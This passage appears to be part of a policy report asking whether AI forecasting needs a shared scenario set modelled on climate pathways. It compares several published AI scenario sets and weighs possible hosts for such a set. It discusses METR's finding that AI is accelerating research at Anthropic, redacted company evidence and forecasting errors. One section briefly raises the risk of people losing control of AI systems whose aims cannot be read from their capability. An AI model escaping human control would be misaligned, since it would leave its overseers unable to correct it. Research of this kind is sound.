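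Klee's plan included common data and an owner, but its purpose was to predict when AGI would arrive. It also had one group both build the models and write the consensus report, a combination that governments had rejected for the IPCC in 2006. A reader also pointed out that the IPCC had a better-defined question to answer.

Marie Davidsen Buhl of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, proposed a small scenario analysis group for people working on catastrophic risks from AI. Its scenarios would be events that might happen within about five years, such as a war between the United States and China, the nationalisation of AI development, or strong evidence that human-level AI is a year away. The group would work out the best response to each event, ask organisations what they would actually do, and look for gaps that recur across scenarios. It would also run simulation exercises.

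Buhl argued that such work is an undersupplied public good, because it helps the whole field more than it helps any organisation that might pay for it. A one-month pilot with two people would cost about $16,000 in salaries. Buhl was only moderately enthusiastic, partly because the best candidates could probably do more useful work elsewhere. The plan also has no common data. A war could break out at almost any level of AI capability, so these scenarios would be more useful alongside a shared set than in place of one.

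In 2024 Convergence Analysis, another research group, began a programme called AI Clarity. The group planned to collect published AI scenarios, identify the parameters on which they differ, combine those parameters in new ways to create more scenarios, and test safety strategies against the full set. It chose to work with scenarios partly because forecasting had not settled the main disagreements. In a forecasting tournament whose results came out in July 2023, experts and successful general forecasters spent months debating the risk of human extinction, but their estimates did not converge.

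Convergence Analysis also founded the AI Scenarios Network, an informal study group in which researchers from civil society organisations criticise each other's drafts, according to the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank that took part. The network could probably grow into a coordinating body like the one IAM researchers set up.

Two other proposals concern scientific agreement more than scenarios. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) recommended two international reports. The United Nations and its member states would produce a broad one every few years, and independent scientists would produce a narrower one on advanced AI at least once a year. The paper argued that the independent scientists should handle forecasts and scenarios, because governments could easily politicise these if they helped write them.

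The second proposal came from Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*. NeurIPS is a leading AI research conference that more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. Bommasani suggested a permanent working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys before and after the conference. His example topics were which tests of AI models to trust and which thresholds laws should use. Agreement on tests would help scenario writers choose a common measure of capability, but they would still have to write the scenarios.

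None of these proposals works out in detail how to adapt the SSPs or RCPs to AI. Carlsen, Nykvist and colleagues (2024) connect the two subjects in their SEI commentary, *Chasing artificial intelligence in shared socioeconomic pathways*, but they want climate researchers to add AI to the SSPs. That would improve climate scenarios without giving AI researchers a set of their own.

### Sets that are becoming common through use

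Researchers adopted the SSPs without a formal requirement to do so, and a set of AI scenarios could spread in the same way. The OECD trajectories have made the most progress, because a second international report already uses them. That report, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), is the latest edition of a review of research on general-purpose AI that governments commissioned at the 2023 summit in Britain. The OECD worked with the report's writers to include all four trajectories.

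The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives each trajectory a possible cause and a historical comparison. It compares Progress Stalls to the speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960, and Progress Slows to the discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after early successes. It compares Progress Continues to Moore's law, the long-running doubling of computing power on chips, and Progress Accelerates to DNA sequencing. These comparisons make the trajectories easy to remember, but they aren't evidence about how AI will develop.

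Hobbs and colleagues offer their trajectories as a baseline for analysing future developments. However, their working paper does not represent the official views of the OECD, and it sets no date for a revision. The British scenarios have a clearer owner, the Government Office for Science, which has already revised them once and offers to help departments use them. It designed them mainly for British policy, although it hopes other governments and companies will find them useful.

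**The Centre for Future Generations**, a think tank, studied the SSPs before writing its own scenarios. It adopted their practice of listing the main drivers first and setting technology within wider patterns of inequality and government capacity. It also drew on scenarios by Shell and the research organisation RAND, and on an earlier story by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*.

The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 parameters and kept nine, each phrased as a yes-or-no question. One is whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. Another is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, agree to binding limits on AI development. The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The staff removed those they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten storylines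 and revised these with the help of 20 experts. They did not assign likelihoods.

The result, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, has five scenarios, each with two endings. In Plateau, a fictional company called FrontierAI bets on a huge training run in 2027. In one ending, the run disappoints, AI stocks fall and society gets time to adapt. In the other, it produces reliable AI agents, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and hackers use versions without safeguards to attack companies and local governments. A reader going by the name Plateau alone would not expect the breakthrough in the second ending.

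The staff also excluded futures in which powerful downloadable models do not lead to large-scale misuse. They did this because they thought misuse mattered more for policy, not because they considered such futures unlikely. The exclusion is reasonable in a set meant to warn governments, but it would be a serious gap in a shared set, because a ministry deciding whether to support open models would see their dangers more clearly than their benefits.

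For each scenario, the centre estimated the size of each year's largest training run and the best AI system's score on RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research tasks. The compute used in the largest run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off, the fastest scenario. The centre describes its RE-Bench figures as illustrations, so other researchers could not use them as shared data the way climate modellers use emissions data.

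appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* comes closest to being maintained the way a shared set would need to be. This German outlook has a version number, a named owner and a date for its latest expert review (6 August 2026). AI tools search for relevant news, and experts check the results. Its three projections cover the next 36 months and differ only in how fast AI capabilities advance.

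Unlike the OECD, the appliedAI Institute assigns probabilities of 5% to a plateau, 50% to the present pace and 45% to faster progress. It also attaches probabilities to policies, which it lists by how soon they matter. A measure that governments would need at the present pace or faster is labelled 95%, and one they would need only if progress accelerated is labelled 45%. This is practical for officials with limited budgets. But if the 36-month period moves forward with each update, researchers will have trouble comparing versions, because the same projection will end in different years.

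The Foresight Institute published two scenarios for 2035 and worked with Metaculus, a forecasting website, on questions about milestones in them. Similar questions could help the owner of a shared set decide when to consider revising a scenario, for example if most forecasters came to think that one of its milestones was out of reach.

The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI whose 40 members serve independently of governments and companies. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans its first comprehensive one for 2027. One of the panel's seven subjects includes AI trajectories, but the UN's announcement (2026) mentions no plan to write or adopt scenarios. The panel also plans to publish shorter thematic briefs, which could be a convenient place to compare existing sets of scenarios.

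### Where four sets fail to match

The table matches scenarios from four sets by how fast AI advances. The matches are rough because only the OECD defined its scenarios by capability alone.

| | Hobbs and colleagues (OECD) | Government Office for Science | Centre for Future Generations | Korinek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Design** | | | | |
| Date | Information to October 2025 | Published June 2026 | Content to April 2025 | Published September 2026 |
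| What varies | AI abilities | Six uncertainties, from capability to cooperation | Mainly speed and concentration of AI development | AI's reach, use and effects on work |
| End year | 2030 | 2030 | 2029 to 2032 | 2030 |
| Main figures | Ability levels, task length | Scores from 1 to 5 | Training compute, RE-Bench score | GDP, wages, jobs |
| **Closest scenarios** | | | | |
| Almost no progress | Progress Stalls | None | None | None |
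| Slower progress | Progress Slows | Slow Burn, Open Frontier | Plateau | Modest |
| Continued progress | Progress Continues | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy | Big AI | Substantial |
| Faster progress | Progress Accelerates | Take-Off | Diplomacy, Arms Race, Take-off | Extreme |

The lower ends of the sets don't match. In the Progress Stalls scenario, AI remains roughly at its 2025 level, while even the weakest AI in the British scenarios is well ahead of the systems of 2026. If a study assumed "slow progress", the phrase could therefore refer to either of two very different technologies.

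The economic scenarios are even harder to align, because Korinek and colleagues combine what AI can do with how much people use it. If people used the AI of their extreme scenario in only 10% of cases, the estimated rate for mid-2026, it would perform 5% of the work instead of 30%. That is close to the 4% in the modest scenario. Progress Accelerates could thus lead to a 2030 economy similar to the one in the modest scenario.

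Adoption may be slow in some industries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that software developers took up coding assistants within one to four years of release, but medical AI often needs another three to five years after it matches doctors in research settings. A shared set of scenarios would need separate figures for capability and adoption, or its users would have to guess which of the two a scenario's name describes.

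The two British scenarios with continued progress have the same AI capability but also correspond to different economic outcomes. In Augmented Growth, employment holds up, roughly as in the substantial scenario. In Transformation Economy, only half of the workers displaced by AI find new jobs, which seems closer to the extreme scenario.

International politics has no consistent place either. The Centre for Future Generations set has a scenario called Diplomacy, about a kind of international cooperation that the OECD and economic sets do not cover. The British set comes closest, with safety standards that allied countries share. The Centre also says that there is "no business-as-usual scenario", because even existing AI can change work and culture. In the modest economic scenario, by contrast, AI raises unemployment by only a tenth of a percentage point.

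Someone could convert all four sets to the same starting date and units, as climate researchers adjust emissions scenarios to match the historical record. This would remove some of the confusion, but it would not supply the missing scenarios and could not show whether an AI agreement slows progress by one year or five.

### Possible hosts

Pouget and colleagues assessed three possible hosts for an annual report on advanced AI: the network of government AI safety institutes, the OECD, and the International Science Council, a non-governmental body that coordinates scientific organisations. Their judgments about the hosts' independence apply fairly well to scenarios too, though they date from 2024. The other entries in the table are rougher judgments.

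| Host | Independence | Speed | Access to laboratory data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Mixed, because governments fund them | Probably high | Strong, but varies by country |
| OECD | Mixed, because 38 governments decide by consensus | Yearly reports | Some, through company reporting |
| International Science Council | Strong, if funding is secure | Depends on funding | Weak |
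| UN panel | Members independent of governments and companies | Full report in 2027, briefs sooner | Unclear |
| NeurIPS | Mixed, because AI companies help fund it | Yearly meeting | Many company researchers, no formal access |
| An AI company's institute | Weak | High | Strong for its own company |

The AI safety institutes have technical staff and contacts with companies, but most countries have no institute. China did not belong to the institutes' network when Pouget and colleagues wrote, and they considered its participation in the report crucial. The OECD has experience with yearly expert reports, but its membership is also limited. The International Science Council is more inclusive and less exposed to government influence, but it often raises money one project at a time.

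A company's institute could work faster than any of these. Korinek and colleagues published through the Anthropic Institute and stated that their views were not necessarily those of Anthropic. That disclaimer may be enough for a research paper whose model others can test. But if an AI developer permanently hosted a shared set, it would be choosing the scenarios that governments use to test rules for AI developers.

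Speed matters more for AI than for climate. Parts of the first British set were already out of date when it was published, more than a year after it was drafted. The Centre for Future Generations spent eight months on its scenarios, starting in August 2024. During that time the Chinese developer DeepSeek released models that narrowed the American lead, and the staff had to change an ending without a structured round of outside review. If the host of a shared set waited for governments to approve each revision, its scenarios would probably always be out of date.

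Access to data is a separate problem, because companies keep private much of the information scenario writers want, such as internal test results and figures on how customers use their models. Pouget and colleagues suggest trusted intermediaries, who could combine and anonymise this information before publication. Safety institutes might do this on behalf of a more independent host. Companies would still have reasons to share flattering figures first, so the intermediary would need common reporting rules.

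### For and against sharing

The best argument for a shared set is that current economic studies of AI are hard to compare. Korinek and colleagues write that estimates of AI's effect on productivity span orders of magnitude and come from different analytical frameworks. They match their own scenarios to other people's results. Their modest scenario is close to an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, the substantial one resembles forecasts that banks and consultants made in 2023, and the extreme one belongs with work such as *AI 2027*. But two studies can reach the same GDP figure from different assumptions about AI. If economists ran their models with the same AI inputs, they could see how much of their disagreement was about economics rather than AI.

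A shared set could also create a false impression of agreement. The existing sets already share contributors. Yoshua Bengio, who has led the international safety reports, co-chairs the UN panel and contributed to the OECD paper as an outside expert. Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty, who co-wrote that paper, advised the Centre for Future Generations, as did Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. Britain's AI Security Institute helped produce the British scenarios, and one of its researchers contributed to the OECD paper. Such overlap is normal in a small field, and the advisers did not all agree, but similar scenarios across the four sets should still count as fewer than four independent judgments.

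Bommasani concedes that the search for consensus can lead IPCC authors to leave out or play down extreme possibilities. AI experts disagree most about these possibilities. A scenario set without probabilities reduces the problem, because people can agree to study a scenario while disagreeing about how likely it is. They would still have to choose which scenarios to leave out. The appliedAI Institute gives a plateau a 5% probability, which one committee might consider high enough to include and another might not.

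Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or story one sees. Users of a shared set might stop considering possibilities outside it, and a wrong assumption would then affect every study. Climate researchers accepted this risk partly because their largest models can run only a few scenarios. AI researchers mostly have no such limit, since an economist can run a model like that of Korinek and colleagues hundreds of times with different inputs. They could use the shared scenarios for comparison and add many of their own. But a government department with two weeks to test a policy would probably use only the shared ones.

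Some groups would also have reasons to try to control a shared set of scenarios. An AI company that wanted lighter regulation would benefit if officials treated a modest scenario as standard, and one that was raising money might prefer an extreme scenario. Governments have similar interests, as the dispute over the IEA showed. Even scenarios written honestly could do harm, because vivid accounts of advanced AI may attract investment in dangerous systems, as Convergence Analysis warns.

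A committee with varied members makes it harder for one interest to capture the scenarios. Partnership on AI, the industry-supported non-profit that published *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive*, has set up such a committee for its own scenario work on jobs, to bring together people who understand the technology and people who understand workers' power to shape it. But adding members with opposing interests would make each revision take longer to agree, and advances in AI might make the scenarios out of date before they are revised.

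## Where the comparison between climate and AI fails

Climate researchers built their shared scenario sets for a problem that changes slowly, follows tested physics and leaves much of its evidence in public records. AI differs on all of these points and several others. Most of these differences would change the design of a shared set of AI scenarios. None of them rules out such a set, though the lack of theory comes close for some kinds of risk.

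| Difference | Climate | AI | What a shared AI set would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A new set about every seven years | Forecasts can change sharply within three months | Short horizon, frequent versions |
| Theory | Tested physics from emissions to warming | No agreed law from capability to harm | More than one metric, several impact models |
| Feedback | Left out by design | Central to the fastest scenarios | Research speed-up as a stated input |
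| Secrecy | Public estimates of emissions | Companies hold the best evidence | Separate figures for released and internal models |
| Concentration | Many emitters | A few leading developers | Variants for developers' decisions |
| Reflexivity | Policy responds over decades | Policy may respond within months | A stated policy assumption |
| Direction of error | The highest pathway proved too high | Capability forecasts mostly proved too low | A high scenario that stays in the set |

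### AI forecasts go out of date within months

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, tries to revise its forecasts every quarter. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the forecasters' dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident.

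Less than three months later, on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Once such AI existed, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world without AI. Kokotajlo, who had previously expected this soonest, had given it even odds of happening before 2029.

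The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic's recent progress was about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues inferred that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They published in a hurry and warned of possible errors. Their different methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

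A set of scenarios without probabilities doesn't become wrong when a change like this makes one of them look more likely. It fails only when the expected future moves outside its range, but this can also happen quickly. In Take-Off, the fastest of the British scenarios published in June 2026, AI surpasses experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. By November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65% chance of that happening before 2028.

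A shared AI set would therefore need a horizon of a few years and a new version perhaps once a year, with an early revision if events moved faster than its fastest scenario. Quarterly versions would follow the evidence more closely, but a study that took a year would be four versions behind when it came out. Even yearly versions would come much faster than the five-year CMIP6 process, and economists can rerun a small model on new inputs far more easily than climate centres can rerun an Earth system model.

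### No tested law connects capability with harm

Climate modellers can calculate how much warming an emissions pathway would cause, with an estimated range of error, using physics that researchers have tested for decades. There is no comparable way to calculate the effects of an AI capability trajectory.

Even the step from one capability to another is uncertain. The AI Futures Project used to predict the arrival of the automated coder from METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that an AI system can do. In August, Lifland and colleagues said it was unclear what horizon would be enough, or whether any finite horizon would be. They added two other methods, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue.

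In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) notes that several people can't usefully share a one-hour debugging task but can divide up a project that would take one person a month. If all long projects break down this way, AI agents that reliably finish 80-hour tasks could carry out projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra doubts that this will work completely, because teams benefit when everyone understands the whole project. The difference between a horizon of 100 hours and one of 1,000 could therefore matter enormously or hardly at all, depending on how well long projects can be divided.

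*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presented METR's latest evidence in November, reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

But climate researchers also lack tested theory when they move from projecting warming to estimating its effects. To estimate economic losses, they use damage functions, which give the loss of output at each level of warming. Tebaldi, O'Neill and Byers note in *Climate Impacts in Scenarios* (2026) that the literature treats these functions as highly uncertain. Shared climate scenarios still work because they supply common inputs and leave the damage estimates to impact researchers, who often disagree.

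A set of AI scenarios could do the same for wages and productivity. Several teams could run their own economic models on the same figures for capability and adoption, and the spread of results would show how much they disagree about economics. This works less well for the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Researchers have little historical record against which to test a model of that risk, and they can't tell from an AI system's capability what it will try to do. They could use a shared scenario as a common story, but they would have trouble using it as an input to a calculation.

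### AI can speed up its own development

The CMIP7 modellers deliberately assumed that warming does no harm to the societies in their scenarios. Tebaldi and colleagues think this may make both ends of the emissions range too extreme. At the high end, climate damage could slow the economy and so reduce emissions. At the low end, droughts and wildfires could destroy forests that a scenario relies on to absorb carbon dioxide.

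Most IAMs can't represent the first effect properly because economic growth is one of their inputs. In many of these models, gradual warming can lower harvests but can't shrink the whole economy. A few teams have added damage functions that reduce economic output, and the resulting change in emissions appears large enough to affect the climate beyond natural variability.

Tebaldi and colleagues propose a joint experiment. Each IAM team would first run a scenario without climate damage and calculate the warming with a simple climate model. It would then apply a common damage function and see how much emissions changed. If they changed a lot, the team would recalculate emissions, warming and damage together, step by step. Modellers would keep producing scenarios without damage for comparison.

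Climate researchers could put this off because their scenarios were useful without it. AI scenario writers can't leave out the effect of AI on AI research, because it drives the fastest scenarios, and METR has now found evidence of it inside a leading company.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period that began in March 2024 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, although AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on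 its own.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on choices in the analysis, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Lorica (2026) also points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

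If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why, though Cotra did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. Suppose each had supplied half. To double the total without faster growth in compute, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
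2. Better algorithms take both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of the work. Two to three times the output therefore takes four to nine times as much work.
3. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more effort. After several months of faster progress, Cotra estimates that they would need to work about ten times as fast.

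Cotra calls this figure very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, which is close to that figure, but people have misjudged their own speed in the past.

Scenario writers can deal with the feedback by making the speed-up of research an explicit input. In a four-year scenario where progress stays at twice the old rate, AI advances as much as it would have in eight years at the old rate. If the rate instead doubles each year, from two to 16 times the old one, AI advances by 30 years' worth. A shared set could include both versions and one without any speed-up, much as Tebaldi and colleagues want to keep climate scenarios without damage. The climate design leaves feedback to later research, which is a reason for AI scenario writers to copy less of that design, but they can still share scenarios.

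### Companies hold the best evidence

Researchers estimate emissions from published energy statistics and can check them against the carbon dioxide in the air. When Schwalm and colleagues disagreed with Hausfather and Peters about RCP8.5, anyone could look up the figures. Outsiders can't check the evidence behind METR's assessment in the same way. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers.

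The redactions cover important steps in the argument. Cotra notes that they include METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that they include the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't check METR's finding that nothing obvious would prevent further acceleration. The scores of unreleased models contradict the idea that Anthropic made one big jump, with its Mythos model, and then continued at the old rate. According to Mowshowitz, a reader who saw only the released models could argue that this is what happened.

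A company's public statements may also be more reassuring than its private ones. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, its central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

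Secrecy does limited damage to scenarios, because scenario writers need to know how fast AI is improving but not how companies improve it. METR could still publish its estimate, the range around it and a list of what it had to leave out. A shared set of scenarios could use such figures to give separate starting points for released and internal models. A study of customer service jobs would mostly need the one for released models, and a study of AI research would need the one for internal models.

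However, METR examined only one company, which gave access voluntarily. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. It also reports that METR acknowledged its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Climate researchers don't need an oil company's permission to estimate global emissions. Until evaluators have similar access to other developers, a shared set of AI scenarios would have to start from a wide range of values, which climate modellers don't need for recent fossil fuel emissions.

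### A few developers can change the path

Thousands of companies and nearly 200 governments influence global emissions, so a climate scenario can usually leave out any one company's plans. An AI scenario can't do this as easily, because only a handful of developers build the most capable models. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow its progress. His first reason, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Governments can also act on individual companies. Parekh recalls that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June.

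AI developers may have less power to slow AI than their small number suggests. In November, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new frontier model in its own AI research, and committed Anthropic to 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this in the AI Futures Project's latest model. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the newest AI model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. The exact figures deserve some caution because an earlier version of the AI Futures Project's model gave a very low probability to November's speed-up.

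Developers in other countries could also carry on. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. If that is right, an agreement between the United States and China matters far more to a scenario than a voluntary delay by one company.

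Climate researchers already use shared policy assumptions to record which countries join a climate agreement and when. A set of AI scenarios could similarly include several variants of each capability trajectory: no slowdown, a pause by one company, a pause by all American developers, and an international agreement. This would make the set larger, but users could see which decisions make a real difference and which only appear to.

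### Scenarios may change what people do

Forecasters who write AI scenarios often want to influence the outcome. Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for predictive accuracy in *AI 2027*, but they also hoped to start a broad conversation about how to steer towards a good future. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and called for an urgent pause or substantial slowdown. Governments might follow that advice, but a scenario could also convince a government that it was in a race and had to move faster.

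This is the weakest of the differences, because people respond to climate scenarios too. Van Vuuren and colleagues gave the emergence of climate policy as one reason emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 had become implausible. Emissions scenarios probably helped bring about that policy, although nobody can say how much. It is equally hard to show that any scenario has changed the course of AI development so far.

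AI policy could change faster than climate policy, since a few governments and companies could agree within months to slow down. A shared set of AI scenarios would therefore need to state exactly which policies each scenario assumes and on what date. Users could then tell whether a scenario was wrong about the technology or relied on a policy assumption that no longer holds.

### Capability forecasts have mostly been too low

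The record of AI forecasts suggests that it would be a mistake for a committee to cut the most extreme AI scenario because the highest climate pathway was judged implausible. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. Most had expected slower progress than occurred. Only the company leaders generally overestimated progress, and not by much.

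The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, until about 2054. An AI-produced solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems appeared in September 2026.

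Specialists in measuring AI made similar errors. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she thought it would exceed 100 hours. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to 75%. The speed-up of AI research was also behind schedule, but nine months later Lifland and colleagues calculated that it was five months ahead of schedule. By contrast, Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right.

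If a committee had left *AI 2027* out of a shared set of AI scenarios in 2025 because most experts expected slower progress, the remaining scenarios would probably have missed the speed-up that METR found a year later. Leaving out the fastest AI scenarios is more dangerous than keeping one that proves too fast, because a government that prepares too late may have no time to correct the mistake, while one that prepares too early wastes some money.

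Past underestimates don't prove that the next forecast will also be too low. Progress could slow, and forecasters who have just been surprised may overreact to one uncertain estimate. Readers can also come to treat a fast scenario as the expected future, as they did with RCP8.5. A shared set of scenarios should therefore keep a high scenario under a name that doesn't suggest it is normal. It should also present capability and economic effects separately, because forecasts of the two have gone wrong in different ways. A committee that wants to narrow the range now would do better to raise the low end first, because AI has already overtaken the OECD's Progress Stalls scenario on software tasks.
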